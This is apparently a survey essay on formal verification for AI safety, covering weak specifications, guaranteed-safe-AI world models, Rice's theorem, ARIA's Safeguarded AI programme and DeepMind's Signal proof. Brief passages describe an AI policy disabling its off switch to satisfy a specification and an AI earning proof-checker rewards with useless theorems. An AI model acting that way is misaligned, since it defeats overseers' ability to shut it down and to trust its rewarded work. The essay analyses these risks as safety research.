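A specification can also be too weak even when all its assumptions are correct. This happened with *IronFleet*, a verified system for running one service on several computers. If a client gets no reply and resends a request, the service should carry it out only once, or a payment might go through twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for repeated requests with a small patch, and the broken program still passed verification.

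An engineer can use the same trick as a test by deliberately breaking a verified program and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't forbid the damage. Replacing "stand back" with "roll up to the flap" would have shown that the robot's specification was too weak. Automated checks are less complete. *DafnyCert* describes an earlier checker that can prove that a specification is strong but not that it is weak.

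Language models add to the risk because they now write specifications as well as proofs. In *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude verify a solver of the kind used to find polynomial Lyapunov functions. Claude wrote almost 18,000 lines and handled individual proofs very well. But ambiguous prompts gave it too much freedom in designing the specifications, and some were weaker than the researchers intended. The researchers could correct these because they knew the code and what they wanted to prove about it, but a customer who receives only the finished proof lacks that knowledge.

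### When the plant leaves the model

A safety proof applies to a real run only up to the first step that the model does not allow. A liveness proof may guarantee nothing about such a run, because the event it guarantees may have been due after that step.

The model of the vehicle in front of the wall allows a slip of at most one metre. Suppose that on each move the probability of a longer slip is at most q, whatever happened before. Over N moves, the probability of at least one longer slip is at most Nq, and so is the probability of a crash. If q is one in a million and a trip takes 100 moves, the probability of a crash on that trip is at most one in 10,000.

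The estimate of q has to come from data, not from the proof. An engineer who observes n independent moves without a long slip can conclude, with 95% confidence, that q is below about 3/n. Showing that q is below one in a million therefore takes about three million such moves on roads like those the vehicle will use.

Two policies covered by the same safety proof can also differ greatly outside the model. Suppose the vehicle is 9 metres from the wall at speed 3, on a road where it slips two extra metres on every move. A policy that always brakes uses 4 metres and then 3, and stops 2 metres from the wall. The policy that picks the fastest permissible speed stays at speed 3 and uses 5 metres. It then brakes as hard as it can, but it needs 7 metres to stop and has only 4, so it crashes. An algorithm that optimizes speed uses up any distance that is spare in the model, so an error in the model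 does more damage.

Models of software also leave things out. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, which starts from fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library large numbers of inputs to find crashes. Its proofs, typically about 600,000 lines long, show that a harness ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without memory errors or failed assertions. They cover only the library calls the harness makes and the operating-system responses in the model, so they give no guarantee for another program that calls the same library in a different order.

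### World models for general AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from vehicles and valves to AI systems that write software, plan experiments or advise people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a three-part framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

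The world model can include uncertainty. One form of the guarantee is that, for every model M in some set,

the probability of harm in M under the AI's policy ≤ ε.

A larger set of models is more likely to contain a good description of the real world, but fewer policies stay below the limit under every model in it. An absolute limit may rule out every policy. If a storm has a 2% chance of causing a blackout when nobody intervenes, a limit of 1% rules out doing nothing. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second plan for a British research programme that grew out of these ideas, therefore gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. The operator's software might then be allowed to raise the 2% chance of a blackout by at most 0.1 percentage points.

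Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), that such systems are the only path to controllable general AI. Testers cannot foresee everything that a system more intelligent than themselves might try, but even that system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI can write both a program and its proof, and a small, well-understood checker then accepts or rejects them. A buyer can run the same checker without trusting the seller. They also propose to recover the algorithms that neural networks have learned and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify, and to build chips that run only programs with a suitable proof.

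### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this plan cannot deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and for the threats that matter most, nobody has a model accurate enough to connect those symbols to events. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting what it does in a human body. Even with a perfect model, nobody can measure the starting conditions as the proof would require. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply the missing models in time, because an AI that could do so would already be dangerous.

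Supporters can reply that a safety model only has to include everything that might happen, without predicting what will. The vehicle's model, for example, only limits how long a slip can be. For DNA, a machine could refuse every sequence not on an approved list, so the proof would be about comparing sequences and would need no biology. This works, but biologists still have to judge which sequences belong on the list, and the machine can't make anything new. Where the model might fail, a monitor can check it while the system runs, but harm may already have begun before an alarm sounds.

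Another reply is to put the guarantee at a digital bottleneck, such as a chip or a cryptographic lock, where engineers built the components to follow a specification. Dickson's objection is weaker here but still applies, because somebody has to confirm that the physical device is the one in the proof and that nobody has tampered with it. Ammann's list of the programme's open problems includes a version of this, which is how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them.

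Social effects are harder. No one has written a formula that separates honest persuasion from manipulation, and people change their behaviour in response to the system being verified. The robot's loophole can also occur on a larger scale. If a specification guarantees safety on the assumption that operators can always switch the AI off, a policy can satisfy it by disabling the switch, which makes the assumption false. A designer can fix that formula, as with the hatch, but only after noticing the problem.

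On present evidence, the critics are right about systems whose effects depend mainly on biology or human choices. Their argument does not apply to a controller with few outputs and well-measured surroundings, for which a conservative model is often available. General AI systems do many kinds of work, so a guarantee may be possible for some of their outputs and not for others.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

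Sceptics sometimes add that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is safe. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

No general test can determine whether a program is safe, meaning that it never gives a forbidden output. Let b be an unsafe program. For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p, discards its output, and then does what b does. The new program is unsafe if p halts, but if p never halts, it outputs nothing and is safe. A general test for safety would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

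The theorem leaves engineers several options. A test may return "don't know", as verifiers do when their time runs out. Engineers can also write a program together with its proof, which avoids testing arbitrary programs. If a program can check each output and some default output is always acceptable, a shield makes any program p safe by replacing unacceptable outputs with the default. The shield changes nothing if p was already safe, so every safe behaviour can be produced by a program that is easy to prove safe.

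This argument requires a program that recognizes unacceptable outputs. The winning region provides one for a speed command near a wall, but checking a DNA sequence or a piece of advice would require the world model whose existence the critics doubt. The obstacle is therefore obtaining that model, and Rice's theorem adds little to the difficulty.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given requirement. But developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They therefore argue that alignment should come from a system's architecture instead of later testing, and that every system should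 reach a final state after finitely many steps.

The construction also requires each operation to leave the system in a state from which the next operation is safe, which is again the idea of a controlled invariant set. For example, a vehicle ten metres from a wall can safely drive six metres forward once, but would hit the wall if it did so again. Requiring the program to halt does not ensure safety, because it can cause harm in its first second and then stop. A thermostat should run for years, so only each round of its computation has to end.

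Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network of fixed size. The computation always ends, and a digital input has finitely many values, so the only barrier to trying them all is the amount of computation required. Undecidability returns when a network runs in a loop with unlimited memory.

### ARIA changes course

The main public attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that verifies what the AI does.

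ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part, but cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then programme director, explained why in ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have selected no applicant. The money went to the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

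The second plan, which Ammann wrote as programme director in May 2026, adds a political reason. International agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and earlier projects have shown that verified software can withstand attack. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. Some of those systems would combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the whole system.

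ARIA stopped funding machine learning because it expected others to provide it, and gave up on a gatekeeper agreement because of politics. Neither stated reason concerns whether the world can be modelled. But the new order of work does fit the critics' view of what is difficult, since it starts with code and leaves physical systems for later. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so this shift would give up the original kind of guarantee in those fields.

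ARIA is still pursuing the theory through 22 listed projects, which are to produce common languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. One of them, led by Alessandro Abate, concerns formal certificates for AI agents. Ammann also expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so another part of the programme develops ways for people to examine them, for instance by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

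Dalrymple argues in the interview that a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* replies that formal code can be sloppy too, and that this matters to anyone who hopes to train a superintelligent system by rewarding formal reasoning. Both can be right, because a sound checker rejects false proofs but accepts theorems that are true and useless. An AI that chooses its own theorems can therefore earn the reward without proving anything useful.

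### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much larger proof than any described so far. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, had verified the Signal protocol's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

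According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the team verified a small command-line program linked with Signal's software library. The proof covers how two people set up a session and exchange messages, but excludes key generation. It applies to the compiled program for one type of processor, so it does not depend on a compiler having translated the source code correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* overstates the scope when it calls this a complete proof of the code behind Signal's encryption.

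The agents first drafted definitions of what each processor instruction does and how the operating system responds. People and AI models then wrote Signal's security goals as formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports. The agents then wrote the proofs in Lean. About 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, one for every 250 lines of proof.

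One specification requires that messages stay protected before and after an attacker temporarily controls a device. The attacker corresponds to the disturbance, but the model limits what the attacker can compute. The proofs against present-day attackers assume that certain cryptographic operations are secure, which nobody has proved. The team used a more abstract model for attackers with a future quantum computer, and proved only that the initial exchange stays secret from them. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof would probably not reveal a tampered version of the app with extra code that copies messages.

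To test the specifications, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into the program, and in both cases the system proved that the program was insecure. IronFleet's specification had failed a similar test. However, two known bugs are a small sample, and the analysis found no new vulnerabilities, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

AlphaProof Code's agents proved that code Signal's engineers had already written meets a written specification. LLM2Cert also verifies a candidate policy, but it handles small control systems and its language model also proposes the policy. The Signal result shows that we can now verify a chosen program as large as real software, but it gives no evidence that anyone can obtain an unknown controller from a proof that one exists.

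The work took four weeks, and DeepMind has not published its cost. Earlier efforts to verify Signal also gave the work a head start. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of a newer part of Signal's code. These proofs are rechecked whenever engineers change the code. By June 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had also started a public project to verify the protocol and its implementation (Lean FRO, 2026).

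The DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications and concluded, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Chaudhuri told *Wired*, according to Xataka, that he does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be setting its own exam. Cade Metz of The New York Times says designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application, so verified software may still let attackers in.

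### Evidence that would move each side

Both sides can point to verified software that has worked in practice. Ammann cites an American military programme in which the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter. This supports the case for verified components, but it is little evidence for or against Dickson's objection, because the attackers targeted the software and the proof did not cover the weather or the rotor.

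A physical trial would be more informative. A team could certify a controller for part of an electricity grid, publish the model and how often they expect the grid to depart from it, and then count the departures over several years. If the rate stayed near the forecast and no accident happened while the grid was behaving as modelled, critics would have to accept that some consequential physical systems can be modelled well enough. If accidents happened without the monitor detecting any departure, supporters would have to accept that their models leave out things that matter. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, which is long enough to start such a trial but probably not to finish it.

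A quicker experiment would be to plant errors in specifications, as Fonseca and colleagues in effect did with the program, and measure how many the reviewers find. If reviewers missed a larger share of errors as systems grew, easier proofs would not make large systems much safer, because the supporters' plan relies on people to review the specifications. If the share they found stayed high, the DeepMind team's approach could extend to much larger software.

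For general AI, the critics should change their minds if someone writes a specification of harm for one open-ended task, such as giving medical advice, and determined adversaries cannot find a harmful answer that it permits. The specification would also have to permit most useful answers, since one that forbade every answer would pass the adversaries' test.
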